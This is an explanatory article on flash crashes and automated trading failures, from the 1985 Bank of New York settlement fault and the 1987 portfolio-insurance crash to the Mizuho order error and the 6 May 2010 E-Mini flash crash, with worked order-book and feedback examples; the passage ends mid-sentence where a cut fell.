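# Flash crashes and automated trading failures

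## What are flash crashes and automated trading failures?

A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. The best-known one hit US share and futures markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. An automated trading failure is a loss or disruption caused by a fault in trading or exchange software, or by how people set it up or used it. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm that lost about $460 million after a faulty software deployment on 1 August 2012. A single event can be both, because the first term describes a price movement and the second describes the cause of a problem.

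These events occur in markets where computers handle most of the trading. Around 2000, people still executed most US share trades by hand, on an exchange floor or at a trading desk. By 2010, fully automated systems handled nearly all orders, according to *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure*, a speech by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. The fastest trading venues could accept an order, execute it and reply in less than a thousandth of a second. At that speed, prices can fall a long way before anyone can react.

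### The order book

An exchange matches buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) at stated prices. Traders add to the list with limit orders, which are instructions to trade only at a stated price or better. A market order is an instruction to trade at once at the best price available. According to the SEC's *Types of Orders*, a guide for small investors, a market order guarantees that the trade will happen but does not guarantee the price. A limit order does not trade if the market never reaches the stated price.

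A large market order can also use up the best offer and move on to worse ones. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types* gives the example of an investor who orders 1,000 shares at a market price of $3.00, gets 500 of them at that price and pays more for the other 500.

The same thing happens to sellers, and how badly depends on the bids available. Suppose a share last traded at $10.00 and someone sends a market order to sell 1,000 shares. The table shows the bids the order might meet on a quiet day and at a moment when most buyers have withdrawn.

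| Bid price | Quiet day: shares wanted | Quiet day: shares sold | Thin book: shares wanted | Thin book: shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $9.99 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.98 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 800 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $9.50 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| $8.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| $5.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 200 |

On the quiet day, the seller collects $9,993 and the price falls by two cents. In the thin book, the same order pushes the price down to $5.00, half of what it was a moment earlier, although nothing about the company has changed. The seller collects $8,280. If buyers then return with bids near $10.00, the next trade takes place near that price, and the price chart shows a small flash crash.

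If the seller had used a limit order at $9.90, only 300 shares would have sold in the thin book, and the other 700 would have been left waiting. A second market order, for 200 shares, would have sold 100 to the last remaining bids at $5.00 and the rest at whatever lower prices buyers were offering. On 6 May 2010, some US shares traded for a penny.

Liquidity is how easily an amount can be traded without moving the price much. A common measure is market depth, the quantity waiting in the order book, but depth alone can be misleading because it doesn't show how far apart the orders are priced. The thin book in the example holds about a fifth as many bids as the full one, yet the price falls 250 times as far because its bids are so widely spaced.

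Liquidity also tends to shrink when people most want to trade, even in the market for US government debt, normally one of the easiest assets in the world to buy or sell. In its May 2026 stability report, quoted in American Banker's *Fed flags overheated markets as top stability risk*, the Federal Reserve said trading conditions in that market at first worsened as prices became more volatile.

### Market makers and their programs

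Many of the bids and asks in a busy order book come from market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and to sell. A market maker might bid $9.99 and ask $10.01, hoping to earn the two cents between them many thousands of times a day. If the price keeps falling, the firm can buy at $9.99, find nobody to sell to at $10.01, and end up holding shares that are losing value. It can protect itself by offering worse prices, smaller quantities or nothing at all.

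High-frequency traders do much of this work. Their programs trade often and at high speed, and hold few positions for long. Schapiro estimated that they accounted for more than half of US stock trading in 2010. Many of them submitted 90 or more orders for each one that was filled and cancelled the rest, so the displayed depth could disappear an instant later.

On the old trading floors, exchange rules required the main market makers, or specialists, to keep supplying offers and barred them from selling aggressively into a falling market. Schapiro described the duties of most registered market makers in 2010 as minimal, and many firms doing the same job had never registered. Firms had programmed many of their algorithms to pull back or leave the market if a broad index moved abnormally.

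If a pension fund sold a million shares in a single market order, the size of the order would push down the price it received, just as the seller above got a worse price because the book was thin. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small ones and time their release. An algorithm might time them by the clock, the price or the pace of other people's trading, and the choice matters a good deal when the market is under strain.

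### Futures, funds and arbitrage

Trouble in one order book can spread to others because many financial products track the same thing. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price fixed now. The E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index of US shares, is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 a contract in May 2010. An investor who owns hundreds of different shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-Minis instead of selling every holding. If shares then drop, the gain on the futures offsets part of the loss.

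Investors can also invest in the same shares indirectly through an exchange-traded fund, or ETF. The fund owns a collection of them, and its own shares trade on an exchange, normally at a price close to the value of its holdings.

Arbitrage keeps these prices close together. It means buying the cheaper of two linked products and selling the more expensive one. If an ETF trades at $99 while the shares inside it are worth $100, an arbitrageur buys the ETF, sells the shares and keeps the difference, less costs. This trading raises the ETF's price and lowers the share prices until the gap closes. Arbitrage also links prices across the many exchanges and private venues where the same US share can trade.

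On most days this benefits everyone, because buyers in different markets pay about the same price. But if the ETF is cheap only because somebody has sold a large block into a market with few buy orders, the arbitrageur's program still buys the ETF and sells the shares. This spreads the fall to markets where nobody had a particular reason to sell. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, describes this happening on 6 May, when arbitrageurs moved from one market to others and disruption was widespread within minutes.

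### Positive feedback

A large order in a thin order book is enough to cause a sudden price drop. The drop usually continues only if falling prices trigger more selling, which pushes prices down further. This loop is called positive feedback because the effect reinforces its own cause.

Stop-loss orders, which many small investors use, can create such a loop. An investor who owns a $40 share can instruct a broker to sell if the price falls to $30. Once the price reaches that trigger, the instruction becomes a market order, which doesn't guarantee a sale price. In an example from Financial Advisor, a share that drops straight from $40 to $20 sells for $20. That sale pushes the price lower and may trigger other investors' stop-loss orders, set at slightly lower prices.

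Feedback loops can run through quantities other than price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) drew attention to one in the official account of 6 May, the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A large investor's execution algorithm was set to sell at a pace of 9 percent of recent trading volume. Its selling helped raise the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

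Markets also have an opposing feedback loop, in which low prices attract bargain hunters whose buying raises prices. Whether a fall stops early or becomes a crash depends partly on which loop runs faster. In *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting*, Schapiro (2011) recounted that long-term investors had told the SEC "over and over again" that they would gladly have bought during the 2010 decline. Sell orders arrived faster than those investors could act, and many stayed out because they feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

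### Faults and interactions

In some of these events, one system did something its owner never intended. This caused Knight Capital's loss and, apparently, a series of small flash crashes between 2012 and 2014, for which the SEC fined Merrill Lynch in 2016. According to NYSSCPA (2020), the society of New York's certified public accountants, Merrill Lynch had poor internal controls, and its activity twice wiped out 99 percent of a company's stock market value.

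In other events, investigators can check each system and find that it did what its builders wanted. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, said that its automated controls "operated as designed" on 6 May. The company had its reputation to protect and could vouch only for its own systems, but Schapiro, who had no such stake in the exchange, gave a similar account of the trading firms. Some firms offered worse prices, some offered smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market. She called these "rational responses by individual market participants" that were, taken together, extremely disruptive.

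The difference matters most for preventing a repeat. A firm can look for a fault in its own program by comparing what the program does with what it was meant to do. That comparison won't reveal a loop that also runs through four other firms' programs, and no firm can remove the others' parts of the loop by correcting its own code. Someone has to look at the market as a whole or limit how far any loop can run.

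The distinction between faulty programs and harmful interactions among working ones is not always clear. A program can work as designed and still be badly designed. For example, an algorithm that sells faster when volume rises may follow its instructions exactly but be unsuitable on a day when much of the volume comes from frightened sellers. A fault can also set off a harmful interaction. One firm's faulty program may send the first bad orders, after which working programs at other firms withdraw their bids and spread the fall.

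### Money lost and market value

The dollar figures cited for these events measure two different things. Knight Capital lost $460 million by trading at bad prices. The trillion dollars most often cited for 6 May 2010 was a fall in market value.

Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares that exist. Suppose the company in the order-book example has 100 million shares. Its market value is $1 billion at $10.00 a share and $500 million after the sale into the thin book. A newspaper could accurately report a $500 million fall in market value, although only 1,000 shares changed hands. The seller received $1,720 less than those shares would have fetched at $10.00. If the price recovers to that level, the buyers gain $1,720 and the owners of the other shares lose nothing.

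The $1 trillion figure is the same calculation applied to the whole market. Haldane (2011), then a Bank of England official, said in his speech *The race to zero* that "$1 trillion of market value" was lost within half an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that the crash erased the same amount in minutes. Fortune (2016) described the crash as "temporarily wiping out" nearly $1 trillion, an important qualification because the loss did not last.

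Slides the SEC (2010) prepared for a joint meeting with the CFTC show how temporary the fall was. At 2:40 p.m. the S&P 500 was 4.35 percent below the previous day's close. A few minutes later it was down 8.58 percent, but by 3:00 it was down 4.90 percent, and it finished the day down 3.30 percent, slightly above its 2:40 level.

The trillion-dollar figure also appears to include the ordinary decline from earlier in the day. Between 2:40 and the low, the index lost a little over 4 percent of its previous closing value. That loss would equal a trillion dollars only if US shares had been worth about $24 trillion, far more than they were in 2010.

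People who sold near the bottom did lose money. Schapiro estimated in 2010 that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in the half hour from 2:30. She calculated that if each order had sold at 10 percent below that day's closing price, those investors would have lost more than $200 million in total. She offered this figure as an illustration, not a count. For scale, $200 million is one five-thousandth of $1 trillion. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices, which would have spared some sellers.

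Automatic sales could also cause less obvious harm. The presenter of the business radio programme Marketplace (2011) told Schapiro that some listeners had received huge tax bills because stop-loss orders had sold their shares during the crash.

Other traders profited from such sales, and many short-term traders had a highly profitable day, according to Schapiro. An individual trader's gain could still be tiny compared with the headline figure. Fortune (2015) reported that US prosecutors accused a London-based trader of helping to cause the "trillion dollar" crash and put his profit at $879,018.

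A price fall that reverses can still do harm beyond trading losses. Schapiro worried most about confidence, because investors who distrust the market may stay out of it, making it more expensive for companies to raise money. In every week between the crash and her September 2010 speech, investors took more money out of equity mutual funds than they put in, though she acknowledged that they may have had other reasons.

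## How had automation and software already caused losses before 2010?

Financial firms lost money through software well before computers traded in thousandths of a second. In 1985, a software fault forced one New York bank to borrow $22.6 billion overnight. Two years later, US share prices fell by more than a fifth in a day while large investors were selling based on similar computer models. In 2005, a Japanese broker mistyped an order, could not cancel it because of a fault in the exchange's software, and lost about 40 billion yen (some $340 million).

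### The Bank of New York, November 1985

After two parties agree on a trade, the seller delivers the securities and the buyer pays for them, a stage called settlement. In 1985, the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that settled most of the big Wall Street brokers' trades in US government debt, according to *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The bank received securities from sellers and passed them to buyers over Fedwire, an electronic network run by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

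On Fedwire, securities and money moved at the same time. If $10 million of government bonds arrived at the Bank of New York, the Fed took $10 million out of the bank's account and paid the sender. When the bank passed the bonds on, it got $10 million back. The account could be overdrawn in between, but normally not for long.

On Wednesday 20 November, the bank handled a record volume of transfers. Its recently installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions. The failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions that the bank needed to tell the Fed where to send each security. The next day, the bank could still receive securities but could not pass them on, so each delivery took money out of its account and almost no money came in.

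*Money, Money, Money*, a chapter of *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book about computing, describes the flaw in more detail. When the system was busy, it stored incoming transactions in numbered places and used a counter to choose the next place. After the counter reached its maximum, it started again from zero, so new transactions overwrote old ones that the bank had not yet processed. Another part of the system was written for a counter that could run into the billions.

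The book puts the maximum at about 65,000, roughly twice the figure that Ennis and Price give. Both numbers would fit a 16-bit counter, a common size at the time, which has 65,536 possible values but can count only to 32,767 if half of them stand for negative numbers. The lower figure has better support, because Ennis and Price drew on congressional testimony by the bank's chairman and the president of the New York Fed. They describe a failure at a certain volume and a damaged database but do not mention a counter, so the counter explanation is less certain.

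Early on Thursday, the bank told the New York Fed only that it was still finishing Wednesday's work. The Fed learned of a software problem at about 11:30 a.m., but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not pass securities on. The bank's overdraft exceeded $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was close to $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. The Fed kept Fedwire open into the early hours so that the bank could deliver what securities it could and borrow from other firms.

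When the network finally closed at 2:15 a.m., the bank borrowed $22.6 billion from the discount window, the Fed's facility for short-term loans to banks. The loan was one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest the Fed had ever made. The bank also miscalculated its position and overdrew its account by another $1 billion.

The bank ran up a further $2 billion overdraft on Friday morning, and the New York Fed then stopped accepting securities for its account for about an hour and a half. Other firms then became less willing and less able to transfer securities among themselves. The bank repaired its systems later that day and repaid the Fed.

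That short stoppage gives some support to the Fed's reasons for lending. Volcker (1985), then chair of the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that refusing to pay on the bank's behalf would have left other firms short of cash and pushed other banks into overdraft. He added that the Fed held government securities and other collateral against the whole loan.

One night's interest on the $22.6 billion loan, at the 7.5 percent annual rate the bank paid, comes to about $4.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*, a report on the hearing, put the interest at $5 million. The higher rate the bank paid on its extra $1 billion overdraft probably explains most of the difference. According to Volcker, the bank earned no interest on the roughly $25 billion of securities it had to finance overnight, so they produced no income to offset this expense.

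The 7.5 percent rate was below what banks were charging each other that day. Volcker said the bank's other transactions with the Fed had cancelled out this advantage, but only by luck, and he suggested a penalty rate for similar cases. In May 1986, the Fed announced a policy on very large borrowings caused by computer breakdowns (Federal Reserve, *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window*, 1986).

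Ennis and Price explain that if a bank expects a cheap rescue after a breakdown, it has less reason to pay for testing and backup systems, and its customers have less reason to choose a more reliable bank. They also question whether the Fed had grounds to step in at all, since the firms in the settlement system had contracts with one another and could have allowed for the risk in advance. But on the afternoon of 21 November it was too late to write better contracts, and the Fed had to choose between lending and letting payments stop.

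### How portfolio insurance worked

The programs most blamed for the crash of 19 October 1987 were following their owners' strategy, unlike the Bank of New York's software, which had malfunctioned.

Despite its name, portfolio insurance was a way of trading and not an insurance policy. Investors reduced their shareholdings as prices fell and increased them as prices rose, hoping to limit their losses without giving up all of their gains. Computer models calculated the right split between shares and cash at each price level, according to Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a Federal Reserve study. The models varied, but a simple rule shows how they worked:

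shares held = multiple × (portfolio value − floor)

The floor is the lowest value the investor is willing to accept. The multiple is the number of dollars the investor puts into shares for each dollar of portfolio value above the floor. With a portfolio worth $100, a floor of $80 and a multiple of 3, the investor holds 3 × ($100 − $80) = $60 in shares and keeps the other $40 in cash.

If share prices fall by 10 percent, the shares are worth 54 and the portfolio is worth 94. The investor should then hold 3 × 14 = 42 in shares, so must sell 12, more than a fifth of the remaining shareholding. If prices rise by 10 percent instead, the rule requires the investor to buy 12.

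The protection works only if the investor can sell as prices fall. If share prices fall by a third before the investor sells anything, the portfolio drops to its floor of 80, and any larger fall takes it below. One investor can usually find buyers in time, but this is harder when many investors follow the same rule and all need to sell at once.

Suppose investors with a combined $100 billion use this rule and so hold $60 billion in shares. Bad news then lowers prices by 10 percent, and they have to sell $12 billion of shares. The table shows the next four rounds in two imaginary markets. Each $1 billion of selling lowers prices by 0.25 percent in the deep market and by 1 percent in the thin one. For simplicity, each round of sales goes through before prices react.

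| Round of selling | Deep market: sales | Deep market: further fall | Thin market: sales | Thin market: further fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.0 billion | 3.0% | $12.0 billion | 12.0% |
| 2 | $2.5 billion | 0.6% | $10.1 billion | 10.1% |
| 3 | $0.5 billion | 0.1% | $5.4 billion | 5.4% |
| 4 | $0.1 billion | less than 0.1% | $2.0 billion | 2.0% |

The original 10 percent fall grows to about 13 percent in the deep market and to 34 percent in the thin one, although the news and the rule are the same. The selling fades in both cases because the investors have fewer shares left to sell. The example leaves out bargain hunters, who would soften the fall. It also leaves out traders who would worsen it by selling early because they expect the insured investors to sell.

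The firms that ran portfolio insurance usually sold stock index futures instead of shares, because futures were cheaper to trade and many of these firms had no authority to trade their clients' shares. Their selling could push futures below the value of the underlying shares. Index arbitrageurs then bought the futures and sold the shares, which pushed down prices on the New York Stock Exchange. On 12 October, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

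People still carried out many of the steps by hand. Portfolio insurers ran their models only from time to time, because the calculations were slow and frequent trading was expensive, and then traded in batches. An electronic system called DOT carried orders to the floor of the New York exchange, where the specialist in each share handled the trade and could delay the opening if orders were badly out of balance. In Chicago, futures traders dealt face to face. The feedback loop therefore took hours or days, which gave other investors time to anticipate it.

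### What happened on 19 October 1987

Prices had been falling since the previous Wednesday, when the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors expected and investors learned of a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for financing takeovers. The S&P 500 lost more than 9 percent that week. By Friday evening, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models indicated they should. Some other institutions guessed that more selling was coming and tried to sell first.

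On Monday morning, sell orders so far outnumbered buy orders that many specialists did not open trading in their stocks. At 10:00, trading had still not opened in 95 S&P 500 stocks, which made up 30 percent of the index by value. The published index used old prices for these stocks, so it understated the fall. The futures market had opened on time, and its prices were dropping fast.

Futures therefore looked cheap compared with shares, partly because the share prices were out of date. Carlson recounts that arbitrageurs responded by sending market orders to sell shares. The shares finally opened at much lower prices, and the arbitrageurs found they had sold for far less than they expected. They bought futures to cover themselves, which lifted prices for a while. But the lower share prices also triggered more sales under the portfolio insurers' models, and the insurers now sold shares as well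 as futures.

The official inquiry, known as the Brady report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), found that three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares on 19 October 1987, and that three sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6 percent that day, compared with 12.8 percent on its worst day in the crash of 1929. Over four trading days, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3 percent of them changed hands.

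Poor information made things worse. The New York exchange reported trades more than an hour late, so investors could not tell whether their limit orders had gone through. Shortly after 1:00 p.m., news spread that the SEC chairman had mentioned a possible temporary trading halt. Some traders reportedly sold at once because they feared a halt would leave them unable to sell.

Another strain came from margin, the deposit that futures traders must keep with their brokers to cover losses. Traders who were losing money during the day had an hour to add to their deposits. The exchange collected this money before it credited the traders who were gaining, so even someone whose gains and losses balanced had to find cash first. By noon on Tuesday, two member firms of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's clearinghouse had not received payments due to them. This started false rumours that the exchange could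 not pay, and the rumours kept some investors away.

Prices recovered unevenly, so this was not a flash crash. On Tuesday morning the Fed promised to supply liquidity, and the market rose at the open, but trading was still badly impaired. Around midday, the Chicago exchanges suspended trading in many index options and futures, and shares in New York began to recover. They fell again once the futures market reopened just after 1:00 p.m. Later that afternoon, shares rose for a longer period as companies announced plans to buy back their own stock.

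### How much did portfolio insurance contribute?

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms named the trade deficit and the tax bill, not portfolio insurance, as the triggers of the fall. In its account, the first fall set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose investors wanted their money back. Other institutions then sold because they expected more of the same, and their selling lowered prices further, which led the insurers to sell again.

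The task force also explained that the insurers had misjudged the danger because, on ordinary days, there were enough buyers for each of them to sell quickly, as their strategies required. It called this an "illusion of liquidity", because there were too few buyers once everyone wanted to sell. Its recommendations included circuit breakers, which US exchanges later adopted.

Five years later, *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, described a version of this explanation, the "Cascade Theory", as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. But economists had already raised several objections by then.

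Share prices fell all over the world in October 1987. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 national markets and found that 19 fell by more than 20 percent that month. Measured in local currencies, the US decline was among the smallest, although portfolio insurance was more common there than almost anywhere else. His comparison makes it hard to argue that portfolio insurance was necessary for a crash, but it does not show how far US prices would have fallen on Monday, October 19, without the strategy, since a steep fall in New York could also push down prices abroad.

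The slow recovery is another objection to blaming portfolio insurance for the crash. If forced selling had pushed prices far below what investors thought shares were worth, prices should have recovered once the selling stopped, as they did within minutes on 6 May 2010. By the end of 1987, the S&P 500 had regained less than half of what it lost on 19 October, which suggests that many investors had concluded that shares were worth less. But the crash itself may have helped to change their minds, so the slow recovery does not rule out portfolio insurance as a cause.

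A third doubt is about the prices that investigators relied on. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's own inquiry traced some of the gaps between futures and share prices to trading delays and late reports. Gaps caused by out-of-date share prices are poor evidence that portfolio insurers had driven futures too low. The exchange had a commercial interest in clearing the futures market of blame, but the late openings in New York are well documented and support this part of its case.

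Official and academic studies never settled portfolio insurance's role in the 1987 crash. Grundfest (1988), then an SEC commissioner, compiled a reading list on the crash in *October 19* and joked about its "conflicting analyses". The evidence best fits the view that portfolio insurance made an existing fall faster and deeper, though nobody has convincingly measured by how much.

### Mizuho Securities and J-Com, December 2005

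On 8 December 2005, shares in J-Com, a small Japanese recruitment company, began trading on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A client had asked Mizuho Securities, a large broker, to sell one J-Com share for 610,000 yen. A Mizuho employee swapped the two numbers and offered 610,000 shares for 1 yen each. J-Com had issued only about 14,500 shares. A warning appeared on the employee's screen, but Mizuho's staff overrode it.

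The exchange's system accepted an order for about 42 times as many shares as existed. The exchange limits how far a share's price can move in a day, so the shares could not trade at 1 yen. J-Com's lower limit that day was 572,000 yen, and buyers rushed in as the price fell to it.

Mizuho noticed the mistake within minutes and tried several times to cancel the order, but a fault in the exchange's software caused it to reject each attempt. The fault appeared only in a rare combination of circumstances, which arose here because the order was priced below the daily limit and the share had not yet opened on its first day. Mizuho also telephoned the exchange, but the exchange did not halt trading.

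Mizuho then started buying the shares itself, which took most of the huge order off the market. By that time, other investors had bought about 96,000 shares, more than six times the number in existence. Since Mizuho could not deliver them, the clearing house had it pay the buyers 912,000 yen in cash for each share. On a share sold at 572,000 yen, Mizuho lost 340,000 yen. At that rate, the 96,000 shares would account for about 33 billion yen of the total loss of about 40 billion.

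The exchange at first blamed Mizuho. A few days later it admitted that its own software had blocked the cancellation, and its president resigned that month. Mizuho sued for about 41.5 billion yen. Under its rules, the exchange was liable to members for such losses only if it had been grossly negligent.

In December 2009, the Tokyo District Court ordered the exchange to pay Mizuho about 10.7 billion yen. The court based the award on the exchange's failure to halt trading once its staff should have seen that something was badly wrong, not on the software fault. It held the exchange responsible for 70 percent of the losses after that point and Mizuho for 30 percent, because Mizuho had made the original mistake. The Tokyo High Court upheld the amount in 2013, and the Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 2015. Mizuho bore roughly three-quarters of the total loss.

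Human error started this failure, and the exchange's software made it irreversible. A check that rejected orders for more shares than a company had issued would have prevented it, and a working cancel function would have made the loss much smaller. The Bank of New York's failure came from a software bug that a test with more than 32,000 transactions could have exposed. Such a test would not have helped the portfolio insurers of 1987, because each firm's model worked as intended and the danger came from so many firms using the same strategy.

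## What happened on 6 May 2010, and what caused it?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500 index, fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. By 3:08 p.m. it was almost back to where it started. Shares and ETFs fell too, and some kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover.

The standard account is the 30 September 2010 report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. They concluded that one very large sell order arrived in a market already short of buyers, and that other traders' programs then made the fall worse. The exchange, several groups of economists and US prosecutors have each emphasised different factors or blamed a different culprit.

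### A busy market with few buyers

Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled investors since the morning, and at about 1:00 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 2.5 percent. Many buyers had cancelled their bids or not replaced them. The CFTC and SEC calculated that buy orders in the E-Mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early in the day to $2.65 billion. In SPY, the largest ETF that tracks the S&P 500, they had fallen from about $275 million to $220 million.

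Trading was nevertheless very heavy. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of E-Mini trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that more than twice as many contracts changed hands on 6 May as on an average day earlier that week. A market can be both busy and thin if traders pass contracts along quickly and few want to keep them.

### The order to sell 75,000 E-Minis

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The staff report did not name the company, but news organisations soon identified it as Waddell & Reed, based in Kansas. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position since the start of the year.

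The company could have asked a dealer to take the whole order or had its own staff enter it piece by piece. Instead, it chose an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute. The algorithm had no minimum price and no minimum time in which to finish.

The table applies this rule to invented volumes, assuming that the market also traded 20,000 contracts in the minute before it starts.

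| Minute | Contracts traded in the market | Program's target | Program's share of that minute's trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1,800 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 45% |

When volume rises from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, one minute later the program's target rises from 1,800 to 9,000 contracts a minute. This cuts the time it needs to sell 75,000 contracts from about 42 minutes to a little over eight. Because of the one-minute delay, the program sells less than its intended share while volume is climbing, and far more if volume suddenly drops.

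On a calm day the rule is sensible, because heavier trading usually means more buyers. It works badly when the extra trading is mostly reselling. Suppose a fund sells 1,000 contracts to a trading firm, which resells them to another firm, and so on until they have changed hands six times. Recorded volume is 6,000 contracts, although nobody has yet bought them to keep. The resales account for 5,000 of that volume and raise the program's next target by 450 contracts.

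On 6 May, the program sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large order, using a combination of manual trading and several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. Market conditions differed between the two days, so it is unclear from this comparison how the slower method would have affected prices on 6 May.

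### From 2:41 p.m. to the five-second pause

High-frequency traders were probably among the first to buy from the program. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally held. From 2:41 through 2:44, they sold about 2,000 contracts by accepting the best bids available instead of waiting for buyers to come to them. Arbitrageurs were buying E-Minis and selling SPY or baskets of shares, which spread the fall to the share market. The E-Mini and SPY each lost about 3 percent in those four minutes.

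High-frequency traders then began rapidly buying contracts from one another and reselling them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total trading volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The CFTC and SEC called this a "hot-potato" effect. During those seconds, the E-Mini fell another 1.7 percent. The remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. The mutual fund company still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

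At 2:45:28, a safeguard called Stop Logic halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. It checks whether waiting stop orders could trigger one another and push the price beyond a fixed range, which for the E-Mini was 6 index points in either direction, or a little over half a percent at that day's prices. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it did at the start of each trading day.

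Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-Mini soon began to rise. CME Group, which runs the exchange, said the pause had given traders time to supply the missing orders. The timing fits that explanation, and five seconds is a long time for a trading program. But a halt triggered by a steep fall will often come near the bottom anyway, so a single case is weak evidence that the pause stopped the fall. CME also had a reason to stress the success of its own safeguard, because it was urging regulators to require similar ones.

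### Trades at a penny and at $100,000

Many individual shares and ETFs reached their lowest prices after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms' programs had automatically stopped trading. Before restarting them, staff had to judge whether the prices on their screens were real, how much more the firm could afford to lose, and whether exchanges might later cancel some trades. If a firm bought shares and resold them, and an exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe shares it did not have.

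Small investors' orders added to the pressure on the exchanges. Large dealers normally filled many of these orders themselves by buying the shares their customers wanted to sell. During the crash, many dealers instead sent most or all of the orders to the public exchanges, where bids were disappearing.

Some of the orders traded against stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at prices so far from the market that nobody expected them to trade. Market makers had to quote both a buying and a selling price at all times, but the rules did not require those prices to be realistic. A firm that did not want to trade could bid one cent for a share and offer to sell it for nearly $100,000, and exchanges sometimes entered such quotes on a firm's behalf.

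Once all the realistic bids for a share had gone, a market order to sell traded at the stub quote of one cent. Some shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, sold for a penny after trading at about $40. Similarly, when the realistic offers to sell had gone, market orders to buy traded at very high stub quotes, in a few cases about $100,000 a share.

ETFs fared especially badly. Market makers value an ETF using the prices of the shares it holds, and on 6 May many of those prices looked wrong. The division of trading among exchanges may also have contributed. Kirilenko and colleagues cite research that found trading was highly divided in the ETFs that fell as far as stub quotes.

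Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98 percent of the shares traded were bought and sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. The other trades were numerous enough to hurt many small investors. The exchanges later cancelled trades in over 300 stocks and funds, all at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 level.

### Was the order large enough to cause the crash?

One early theory was that somebody had mistyped an order, as had happened at Mizuho in 2005. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published 12 days after the crash, reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, according to Compliance Week. By September, after analysing trading records and interviewing trading firms, the agencies' staffs had concluded that the mutual fund company's order triggered the crash.

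The next day, CME Group objected that the order was too small to deserve so much attention. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded on 6 May. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when prices fell fastest, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME added that other traders could not see the order's full size, so they could not have been reacting to it.

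The 1.3 percent figure is of limited use because it compares a sale in one direction with a total that includes every contract that traders bought and resold within minutes. It is more useful to compare the sale with the gap between how much investors sold to stay out of the market and how much others bought to keep. Kirilenko and colleagues measured this gap using accounts that ended the day with a large position relative to their trading. While the E-Mini was falling, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought.

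The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the same 13 minutes, slightly more than the gap between long-term buying and selling. Without the program, the two might have roughly balanced. This estimate is imprecise because the falling price itself attracted some buyers and frightened other traders into selling.

CME's figure for the last few minutes is harder to rebut. The program was supposed to match 9 percent of recent volume, but its share was below 5 percent. One likely reason is that volume was growing too quickly for a rule based on the previous minute, as in the second row of the table. Others therefore did more than 95 percent of the selling during the steepest part of the fall, though some of them were probably reselling contracts they had bought from the program. The figure is still evidence against the popular account, in which the program drove the price down by selling faster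 and faster until the market crashed.

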